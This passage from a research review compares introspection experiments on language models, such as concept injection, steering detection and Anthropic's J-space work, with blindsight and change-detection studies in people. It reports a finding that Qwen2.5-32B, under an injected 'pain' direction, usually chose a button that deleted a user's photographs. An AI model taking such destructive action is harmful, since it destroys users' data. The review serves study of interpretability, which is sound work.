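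The document's content is only part of the explanation. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did best with meaningless filler text in place of the document, reaching 84% accuracy averaged over injected and normal runs. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same informative document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. A model that fails under one prompt may therefore succeed under another, and a prompt that helps one model can invalidate the test for another.

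The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, and read its answer at layer 62 with the logit lens. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and never identified "cats" or "bread".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues set out what different accounts of their results can explain, in a table summarised here.

| Account | What it can explain | What it cannot explain, or what remains untested |
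|---|---|---|
| The injection disturbs the model or pushes it towards yes | Some shifts on questions where the model is already unsure | Answers to clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points. Random noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, against 21.1 for concepts |
| The injection makes words related to the concept more likely | Such words in free text while the vector is active | The model chose a number from a shuffled list after the vector was gone |
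| The model detects only that something is unusual | The shift from no to yes | It cannot account for picking out the concept |
| The injected pattern persists and later processing reads it | All the behaviour observed | Detecting and identifying the concept may use different mechanisms |
| The model represents its own state as a state | No result requires it | Untested |

They claim only that the injected pattern persists and that the model uses it to answer. In the terms used earlier, the model has privileged access but may be doing only first-order processing.

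The comparison with blindsight works for the effect of the prompt but not for the signal at layer 60. Researchers measured that signal, so it is more like a brain recording than like DB's pointing, which was his own response. The effect of the prompt is similar to that of changing GY's instructions, after which he pressed the button for far more stimuli. In both cases, new wording brought out reports that the first wording had missed.

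### An injected "pain" state

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara tested a state with larger effects on behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. They called it the pain direction, a name that reflects how they found it and does not mean that the model feels pain.

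Ferrara added this direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the model whether it had undergone pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Because the direction also changes what the model writes, Ferrara compared each report with one the same model gave after reading the same altered answer without the direction added.

The models hardly ever reported the state. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model, wording, strength and emotion in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In 106 of them, the model never named the emotion correctly with the direction added in a trial where it failed to do so from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

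A probe could still tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone. The probe read the activations at the last token before the report, which avoids the problem of averaging over the prompt.

The state also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under the sadness direction. When the other button did nothing, it deleted the photographs in about 56% of trials under either direction. In a related version of the task, the model's choices also depended heavily on which button came first.

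One of Ferrara's tests closely matches the forced choices used with patients. The models had to choose between two named states and could not answer "nothing". DB and GY did well when they had to guess, but the models' choices did not shift towards pain or sadness. Caution about claiming a state therefore cannot easily explain why the models do not report one. Their behaviour shows only that the state influences them, which is the most basic of the six kinds of self-access.

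The unmodified models mostly said that nothing had changed, rather than choosing an emotion close to pain. "Pain" may have been the wrong answer to expect, but that would not explain most of their errors. With the direction applied, Llama-3.1-8B wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of 160 completions in the test contained a word for physical pain. Unaltered Qwen models often judged the altered answers to be sad.

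The models might also need to be in the state while they answer, so Ferrara kept the direction active throughout the question and the report. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of trials when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The direction was biasing Llama's judgements in general, which would have looked like self-access without the second measurement.

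### Training a model to report

Ferrara trained the models to report the state. A small set of additional weights, trained on 80 tasks, let them name the right condition on all 40 new tasks. The transcripts were identical in every condition, so the information had to come from inside the models.

The models learned a narrow skill. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report six directions and tested it on five new ones. It identified the trained directions correctly every time and the new ones in 0% to 6% of trials. In every trial with sadness, the new direction closest to pain, it answered "pain".

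In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect steering, in which researchers add a vector to change a model's behaviour. Ferrara reports that the models detected concepts that were not in their training and gave no false alarms when no vector was added. But according to the pain study, detection generalised only to concepts whose vectors were close to those used in training.

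Training therefore shows that a model's answers can convey this information, but not that the model had an unused general ability to introspect. It may instead have learned to classify certain patterns, much as the probe does, and to use the result in its answers.

### The same gap in judgements about text

A gap between what a model represents and what it says may have nothing to do with self-access. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A shift in the response criterion cannot cause this reversal, because it affects all texts alike, so the models must have been using the evidence the wrong way round. Post-training lowered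 the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average.

Post-training can also improve models' answers. Several base models gave poor answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes could classify the statements as true or false almost perfectly. After post-training, the answers matched the probes' results. Laubrock also fine-tuned one model with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages.

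A pilot test gave a result much like Qwen's constant "no". Four commercial models judged whether short chat messages were AI-written, and two of the models had written some of the messages. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

A model may fail to report a state that a probe detects because it has trouble turning represented facts of any kind into answers. To attribute the failure to self-access specifically, researchers would need to show that the same model can report facts about its input text that a probe can decode equally well.

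### A small set of reportable representations

The studies so far start from a model's internal state and check whether the model reports it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for the representations that a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens, which treats all layers as if they represented information in the same way. The Jacobian lens first converts a layer's activations h into the form used by the final layer. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in h would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens computes WJh instead of the logit lens's Wh, with a rescaling step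 between J and W, and gives each word in the vocabulary a score. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one context, so a high score means that the model is generally disposed to say the word, now or later.

Only about 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at once. The researchers call the set of their possible combinations the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

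To test whether reports depend on it, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When they swapped that pattern for "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

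The researchers picked out these patterns by their effect on the model's words, so it is no surprise that changing them changes its words. Results on tasks that played no part in the search are more informative. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the model still wrote fluently after the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text. It also answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

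Another experiment comes closer to blindsight than the reports about injected states do. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model used correct information about the language to write that was missing from its report, much as DB used information to reach that was missing from his account of what he saw.

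This may also explain why the models in Ferrara's experiments did not report the changes made to them. A probe can read any consistent pattern in the activations, but a model may only be able to report patterns in the J-space. Zeroing part of a layer or adding a random vector may leave nothing there that corresponds to a word. The pain direction might also lie mostly outside the J-space. In Llama, adding that direction left the final score for the "pain" option almost unchanged, while adding the direction for "ocean" clearly raised the score for "ocean". Applying the Jacobian lens to Ferrara's models would test this explanation.

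### How close is this to a workspace in the brain?

Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, though they have an obvious interest in a result that supports their theory.

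They divide what a conscious machine would need into two parts. The first is global availability, meaning that information can serve many different uses, and they think the J-space has it. The second is self-monitoring, for which they see only preliminary signs. The distinction matters here because "Soccer" in the J-space is a thought about a sport, and a model can report such a thought without representing anything about its own processing.

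Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way, and loops between brain areas keep it there. A language model passes information through its layers only once for each token. In later analyses, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space does settle abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. The J-space also seems to hold more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But many of its 25 or so words overlap in meaning, and Gurnee and colleagues later estimated that it holds about six separate ideas.

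The commentary also led to a new experiment, based on the task in which GY had to choose where a pattern had not appeared. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the representation of "France" from the early layers of the workspace, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it became about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Phillips could attribute GY's mistakes to caution, but in this experiment the researchers know that they removed one representation, and that avoiding "France" depended on it more than naming France did.

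Dehaene and Naccache want to know whether the J-space also represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. The main evidence for such self-monitoring so far is that words such as "damn" appear in the J-space after the model is told to suppress a thought and fails.

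## Can one notice a change without knowing what changed?

Some people with damage to V1 notice events in their blind field, although they see nothing there. Overgaard and colleagues recount that DB described "feelings" when a stimulus appeared. Weiskrantz later divided blindsight into type 1, in which patients report no awareness of any kind, and type 2, in which they are aware that something happened but not of the thing itself. Type 2 awareness usually occurs when the stimulus moves fast or has high contrast. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* mentions soldiers who could detect motion in their blind fields but could not describe what had moved.

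These experiences seem to be common. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients reported something in the blind field at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One said, "I could sense there was movement".

But patients with type 2 blindsight often know more than that something changed. *Area V5* reports that GY was aware of which way a fast, high-contrast target was moving. Experiments on people with normal vision give cleaner evidence, because the researcher decides exactly what changes and what counts as identifying it.

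### Sensing before seeing

People often miss a large change between two pictures if a blank screen briefly separates them. Rensink (2004), in *Visual Sensing Without Seeing*, used this effect to test whether people can feel a change before they see it. Forty people watched a photograph alternate with an altered copy. They pressed a key when they felt that something was changing, and again when they could see what it was.

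Twelve of the 40 participants fairly often left at least a second between the two presses, without too many false alarms when nothing changed. They left a gap this long on 82 of their 504 trials with a change, and the average gap was 2.35 seconds. Rensink estimated their d′ for sensing at 2.13 or more.

Rensink proposed that sensing a change depends on a separate process from seeing it, one that gives only a "nonspecific alert". The simplest explanation is that both depend on one process, with a lower threshold for sensing. Rensink argued that if sensing were an early stage of seeing, it should come sooner than seeing does. But when an object appeared or moved, people took longer to sense the change than to see such changes on trials without sensing. After sensing a change, they also took about as long to see it as if the trial had just begun.

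The comparison of times is weaker than it looks because trials with a long gap were probably harder. A faint suspicion on a hard trial can easily come later than full recognition on an easy one.

In *Visual sensing is seeing*, Simons, Nevarez and Boot (2005) offered a more ordinary explanation, that some people may press the key as soon as they suspect a change, then wait to see it again before pressing a second time. Rensink had thought one second was long enough for that check, but the sequence of pictures took 1.28 seconds to repeat. When Simons and colleagues reran the experiment and raised the cutoff to 1.5 seconds, more than 80% of the people who had seemed to sense changes no longer qualified. Those people also gave more false alarms than the others, as one would expect if they needed less evidence to make the first press. This explanation covers most of the short gaps, but it would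 require several rounds of checking on the 17 trials where Rensink's observers waited five seconds or longer.

### Removing the second look

Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, showed each pair of pictures only once, so nobody could wait for the change to repeat. In the first of four experiments, ten people saw pairs of photographs of the same woman. One of nine features, such as her hat or necklace, differed on 100 trials, and none differed on another 40. The observers said whether anything had changed and, if they said yes, picked the change from a list of nine.

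Someone who says yes by guesswork will usually pick the wrong feature, and this looks just like detection without identification. Howe and Webb therefore worked out how many such trials guessing would produce in a person who either sees a change completely or misses it completely:

expected wrong picks = Q × P × (A − Y) / (1 − P).

Suppose someone says yes to 73 of 100 changes and has a false-alarm rate of 25%, meaning they also say yes to 25% of the unchanged pairs. The 27 changes they said no to must be 75% of the changes they missed, so they missed 36 and said yes to 9 of those anyway. A blind guess has an 8/9 chance of picking the wrong feature, so we would expect 8 wrong picks from those 9 guesses. Only wrong picks beyond those 8 would count as evidence that the person detected a change without identifying it.

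The table gives the averages for all four experiments, out of 100 changes.

| What changed | Detected | Identified | Detected but not identified | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine features in a portrait | 73.0 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| The same, with the portraits upside down | 67.6 | 47.2 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Three of 30 discs, all from red to green or all from green to red | 88.7 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
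| Two of 15 rectangles, whose red and green halves swapped | 56.5 | 45.3 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

The excess was reliable in the first three experiments but not in the fourth. It rules out the idea that people either see a change completely or miss it. It does not yet show that detection and identification use different processes, because choosing one feature from nine takes more evidence than saying that something changed, so a single weak signal could be enough for detection but not for identification. Howe and Webb mention an earlier case of this kind, in which people needed about half as much contrast to detect that a pattern of stripes had shifted as to tell which way it had moved.

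The last two experiments go further. When the discs changed, the overall balance of red and green changed too, and a person could notice that without knowing which disc had changed. When the rectangles swapped halves, the balance stayed the same, and detection without identification largely disappeared. So the observers were probably detecting a change in the scene as a whole. They may still have known something about what changed, namely that there was now more red.

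### Preferring without noticing

In the reverse case, a difference would influence a person without the person noticing it. Marshall and Halligan (1988) seemed to have found such a case in a patient with neglect, who ignored the left side of what she looked at. They showed her two drawings of a house, one of them with flames on its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when they asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that was not burning.

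Bisiach and Rusconi (1990), in *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect*, reported four more patients who missed differences on the left of drawings but whose preferences sometimes reflected them. Tracing the outline with a finger seldom helped them find the difference, even though the finger had to pass over it. *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 review, still presents the effect on preferences as a normal feature of neglect.

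A much larger study casts doubt on that. Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, gave a computerised version of the test to 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. By the criteria fixed in advance, one person reliably preferred the intact pictures while calling the pairs identical, and that person did not have neglect. Looser criteria added five more people, only one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six also avoided pictures that had shading in place of the fire. Their choices therefore reflected some trace of an added mark, but probably not knowledge that a house was on fire. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* found no trace in a different task, where patients responded to missed objects exactly as they did when no object was there.

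Even the original case would not complete a double dissociation with Howe and Webb's observers, because preferring the other house requires only responding to a difference, not identifying it. Completing it would take someone who correctly identifies a change but fails to detect it. Howe and Webb discuss one candidate, an experiment in which people who reported no change could still say, better than chance, which of two rectangles had turned. Critics replied that these people may only have remembered that the other rectangle had not moved.

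### Injecting a known concept

A researcher testing a language model can choose both the change and its content. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mainly with Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the company's most capable models.

1. Lindsey picked 50 words at random, prompted the model with "Tell me about" and one of the words, and recorded the activations just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get the concept vector v.
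2. A new prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network.
3. Lindsey added αv to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. This worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, with a strength α of 2 or 4.
4. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. Another model graded the reply. It counted a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

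Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The rate of detection alone could be higher, though the 20% figure is often quoted as the detection rate. The models Anthropic released to the public gave no false alarms in 100 trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials, so rates much above 3% are unlikely.

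The rule about order excludes replies in which the model learns of the injection by reading its own words. In one such reply, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres. Lindsey also changed the question so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This let it mention the injected word without claiming to detect an injection, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

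Because a success requires both abilities, the score does not show when a model has only one. When Lindsey injected random vectors at a high strength, Opus 4.1 noticed them on 9 of 100 trials, and the concepts it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. In the opposite case, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". This is the closest match in a model to the patient who chose the house that was not burning, because the injected concept affected the answer even though the model denied detecting anything.

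*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds a way to measure naming separately from detection. The researchers start the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model supply the name. They can then measure how well the model names concepts that it would otherwise have denied detecting.

### Two large open models and 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald ran the test on a much larger scale and scored detection and identification separately. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns at different layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials with Qwen3-235B and 26,272 with Llama 3.1 405B. The rates below are averages over strengths and include only coherent replies.

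| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest identification rate | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

In Qwen, detection and identification peak at layers far apart, which is hard to explain if a single process produces both. But in Llama, both rates peak at layer 30. Qwen's peak at layer 70 also falls in a range where few of its replies were coherent and where an injection can push the word almost directly into the output.

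Some of the yes answers are not detections. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still said yes more often about injections into itself than on these control questions, so a willingness to say yes does not fully explain its answers.

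Lederman and Mahowald first read the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as a sign of direct access. They withdrew that reading after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself lowered the rate of yes answers as much as a prompt about another model did.

### Apples

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong names, and "dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common error, at 21.3%, although the word was not among the 821 concepts.

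A wrong answer can still carry information. Manning and Kartsounis (1993) suggested that the false reasons patients give in the burning-house test reflect how much of the left side they have registered without awareness. If Qwen had partial information about the injected concept, its wrong answers should likewise tend to be related to that concept, such as "gold" for "silver". Lederman and Mahowald found no such tendency. Qwen's wrong answers tended to be concrete, pleasant words whatever concept they injected, even when they excluded every "apple" from the analysis.

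Their grading exaggerates the contrast, however. They told the grader to accept any related word as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", so the remaining errors were unrelated to the concept almost by definition. The low identification rate is better evidence, because even with this generous grading, Qwen's rate did not exceed 13.9% at any layer.

### Changing one ability and not the other

High detection with low identification could still mean only that identification is harder. To show that the two have different causes, a researcher has to change one while keeping the other mostly the same. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in two ways.

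In the first, they primed the model. The transcript normally has the model acknowledge the set-up with "Ok" before the question about injected thoughts. They replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Without an injection, the primed model still never claimed to detect one. With an injection, priming raised identification more than detection at every layer in both models. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in identification, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and 11.4 points in detection.

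A model can identify a concept only on trials where it also reports detecting one, so more detections alone would raise the identification rate. Looking only at trials with a reported detection removes this effect. In Llama at layer 40, priming raised detection from 28.7% to 36.5% and identification from 8.1% to 17.4%. Among trials with a reported detection, the share with the right name rose from 28% to 48%, so priming improved naming as well as detection.

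People respond to hints in a similar way. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* describes an experiment by Turatto and Bridgeman in which colour cues showed which items were most likely to change. The cues greatly helped people identify a change of shape but only slightly helped them detect it.

In the model's case, though, the hint was the answer. After detecting that something was wrong, the model could find the strange word "Bread" in the transcript and report it. This would support the view that identification draws on different information from detection, but the report would not reflect knowledge of an internal state. Priming with "Bread" while injecting "silver" would show how often the model just repeats the visible word.

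In the second experiment, which used only Qwen, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, so the vector did not need to be present while the model wrote its answer. But when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, the model mentioned the concept much less often, so many of the correct names at those layers must have come from the vector pushing the word into the reply as the model wrote it.

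This result does not extend to the layers where detection was strongest. At layers 20 to 40, the model mentioned the concept about as often whether or not the injection continued, so some information about the concept must have remained there after the vector was gone. Information also remained in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose model could still pick the concept from a list after they removed the vector. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can persist and affect the answer even if the process that detects the injection doesn't use it.

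### The right name comes late

Lederman and Mahowald also measured when names appeared in Qwen's replies. Wrong names, including "apple", came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35. For layer 35, they also had a grader read 2,915 replies a little at a time. The yes or no answer was often clear from the first token, wrong names followed, and correct names came last.

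The model's early "yes" means little by itself, because the question asks for it first. Correct names come later than wrong ones, which is more informative. If the model had recognised the concept when it detected the injection, correct names should come just as early. Instead, the model seems to fall back on "apple" unless the continuing injection has had time to push it towards the right word.

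This also affects how to interpret the 20% success rate for Opus 4.1. Lindsey's rule about order ensures that the model did not infer the injection from having said the word. But the model may not have known the concept when it said yes, because the injection continued throughout the reply and could have supplied the name later.

### Scoring a model that has a favourite guess

A favourite guess can make a model look as if it identifies concepts when it does not. In a hypothetical test, ten concepts, including "banana", "cherry" and "ocean", are each injected 20 times. The model says yes on all 200 trials, and it answers "apple" on 15 of the 20 trials for every concept. It answers "ocean" on the other five "ocean" trials and "dog", which is unrelated to any of the concepts, on the remaining 45. A lenient grader accepts "apple" for the two fruits, so 30 of the "apple" answers count as correct.

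| Answer | Given when it fits the injected concept | Given when it does not | Marked correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 30 of 40 trials (75%) | 120 of 160 trials (75%) | 30 | 30 |
| "ocean" | 5 of 20 trials (25%) | 0 of 180 trials | 5 | 0.5 |
| "dog" | never fits | 45 of 200 trials | 0 | 0 |

The raw score is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. To find out what guessing would earn, the researcher keeps all the model's answers but shuffles them among the trials. "Apple" makes up 150 of the answers and fits a fifth of the trials, so it would be right 30 times on average. "Ocean" would be right 0.5 times. The expected score is therefore 30.5 out of 200, or 15.25%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

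(0.175 − 0.1525) / (1 − 0.1525) ≈ 0.03,

where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification. Almost the whole score came from the model's fondness for apples.

A model can have a real ability even when its average is near zero. If it had given its five "ocean" answers on random trials, the chance that all five would fall on "ocean" injections would be about six in a million. Researchers should therefore compare hit and false-alarm rates for each concept, that is, how often the model names it when it fits and when it doesn't. Strict matching would also help, since it would remove all 30 points for "apple" in this example.

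Shuffling corrects for guessing, but not for the vector itself making the model more likely to say the word. Correcting for that requires measuring how often the model says the word under the same injection when the question is not about its thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* includes this comparison for models that also take images. Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported most injections, named the concept in 8.7% of trials with the injection alone, but less than half as often when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. Its correct names are therefore no evidence that it identified anything internal. Gemma-3-27B was the only model to name concepts more often when the prompt asked about its thoughts. At its best setting, it detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials without also reporting it as part of the image. Detecting an injection without being able to identify it is therefore not a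 fixed property of language models.

### Does this match Nisbett and Wilson?

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a classic paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that people often explain their own behaviour using a plausible theory rather than knowledge of its cause. If the comparison holds, the model detects an anomaly but makes up what it was about. The making-up fits the results well, since the model says "apple" early and fluently, and the word seldom has anything to do with the injected concept.

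The first half fits less well. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about why people act as they do, and they accepted that people know a good deal about what is on their minds. Qwen gets the content of its state wrong, which they thought people usually get right. Their argument also doesn't require a process that detects anomalies. Rensink's "nonspecific alert" is a closer human parallel, although the evidence for it is disputed.

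Nisbett and Wilson also held that people's explanations tend to match what an outside observer would guess. If the same is true of Qwen, an unaltered copy should also guess "apple". The evidence so far is mixed. Unaltered Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% in response to "Name a word", but less than 0.01% in response to "What word are you thinking of?" Llama gives it 0.01% even for "Name a word", yet "apple" is its most common error.

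The injection itself may favour the word "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts such as "statement" and "editor", Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, but it did not do so without an injection. To test this directly, researchers could start an unaltered model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and record which concepts it names. If these matched the altered model's errors, "apple" would be an ordinary guess of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. If they did not, the injection would be shaping the guess, even though the guess carries no information about the injected concept.

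## When a model reports a change inside it, what has it detected?

Qwen's tendency to answer "apple" affects only the part of its report that names the injected concept. At the best layer, the "yes" before the name appeared in over half of the trials with an injection and in none without one, so it looked more trustworthy than the name. But several processes could produce that pattern, and some of them involve no information about the model's own state as such. The table gives the four main explanations.

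| Explanation | Why the model says yes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A general push towards yes | The injection raises the score of "yes" for any question | "Is the Earth flat?" shifts as much as a question about injected thoughts |
| Unusual output probabilities | To a model pushed towards "bread", an ordinary transcript looks unlikely | Reports depend on how badly the text fits the injected concept |
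| A sense that something is odd | Something departs from normal, in the text or inside the model | A strange prompt also gets a yes |
| A representation of its own state as altered | The model represents the change as a change in its own processing | The model can use this information elsewhere, for example to lower its confidence |

More than one of these could operate in the same model, and different models may say yes for different reasons.

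The first is an example of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an injection causes an accurate report through a causal path that doesn't include the reported state. Asking a model to name the injected concept is especially vulnerable to this problem. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett think asking it to detect an injection is a better test, because a "bread" vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. However, the vector could still have a direct connection to the word "yes".

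### A push towards yes

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for such a push in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and then asked whether it had detected one. They compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" rather than counting its answers. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 points lower than "NO", a probability of about 2% if those are the only two options. An injection at the earliest layer and the highest strength narrowed the gap by 3.19 points. When the researchers counted any narrowing as a detection, accuracy reached 97.3%.

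They then injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and the gap narrowed by 3.22 points. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 points on average. The model's answers about injected thoughts therefore contained no more information than its answers about breathing underwater.

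An AUROC calculated from these scores would have looked excellent, because the scores separated altered trials from unaltered ones. A sham trial would miss this problem, which only shows up when the model is asked an unrelated question under the same injection. The 97.3% also doesn't measure what the model would say, since even at that setting "YES" was 0.77 points behind on average, with a probability of about 32%.

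Counting yes answers can hide a general push toward "yes", because the same push changes the answers a lot when the model is in doubt and hardly at all when it is nearly certain. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a document about introspection, the injection raised "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. That is a shift of about 4.4 points in log-odds, where each point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The same shift would raise "yes" by only 0.08 percentage points on a factual question that started at 0.001%. Their finding that clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points therefore does not rule out a general push. The model's correct choices from a list of concepts are better evidence.

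*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested a simple version of this explanation in Gemma3-27B, in which the model says yes when a concept's vector happens to point in a single "yes" direction. For pairs of concepts A and B, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors, both as A − B and as B − A. If a single direction were responsible, the two could not both produce a yes. But both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it usually missed. This rules out a single "yes" direction, but a large enough disturbance in many directions could still make the model less likely to answer "no".

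### Finding the altered sentence

A bias towards answering yes doesn't help a model answer a question that isn't yes-or-no. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences and injected a concept at one of them. They then started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought in one of the sentences, leaving it to supply only the sentence number. They injected at each of the ten sentences in turn, so neither the content of a sentence nor a preference for certain numbers could produce a high score.

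The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When two sentences had injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both results depended on injecting at the first few layers. For injections from about the middle of the model's 32 layers onward, accuracy was no better than chance.

Researchers made the same change with GY when they replaced yes/no questions with forced choices, and in both GY and Llama the forced choice revealed information that the yes/no answers did not. The explanation is easier to trace in Llama. Language models have components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a version with five sentences, after an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The logit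 lens then showed accuracy rising gradually from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for this to happen.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model detects the disturbance with the same general mechanisms it uses to process ordinary text. That makes the result real but modest. At layer 2, a model has done little beyond processing a sentence's individual words, and a vector added there may act much like an out-of-place word.

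### Odd text or an odd state?

In the second explanation in the table, a model under a "bread" injection expects text about bread and infers from its absence that something is wrong. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that this could account for some of their large models' behaviour, but not all of it. If a simple version of the explanation is right, detection should fall when the word "Bread" appears in the transcript, because the text then fits the injection better. Detection did not fall in their priming experiment, but the model may have noticed the misplaced word as a second oddity, so the result does not rule out the simple version.

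The third explanation is harder to exclude because, in a test with only injected and normal trials, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but the experimenters don't alter the activations.

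The researchers first gave the models two answers to choose from, an injected thought or no disturbance. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reported many real injections and gave very few false alarms on normal trials, as Claude had. But both also reported injections on gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection answer too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the two-answer test and failed the three-answer one.

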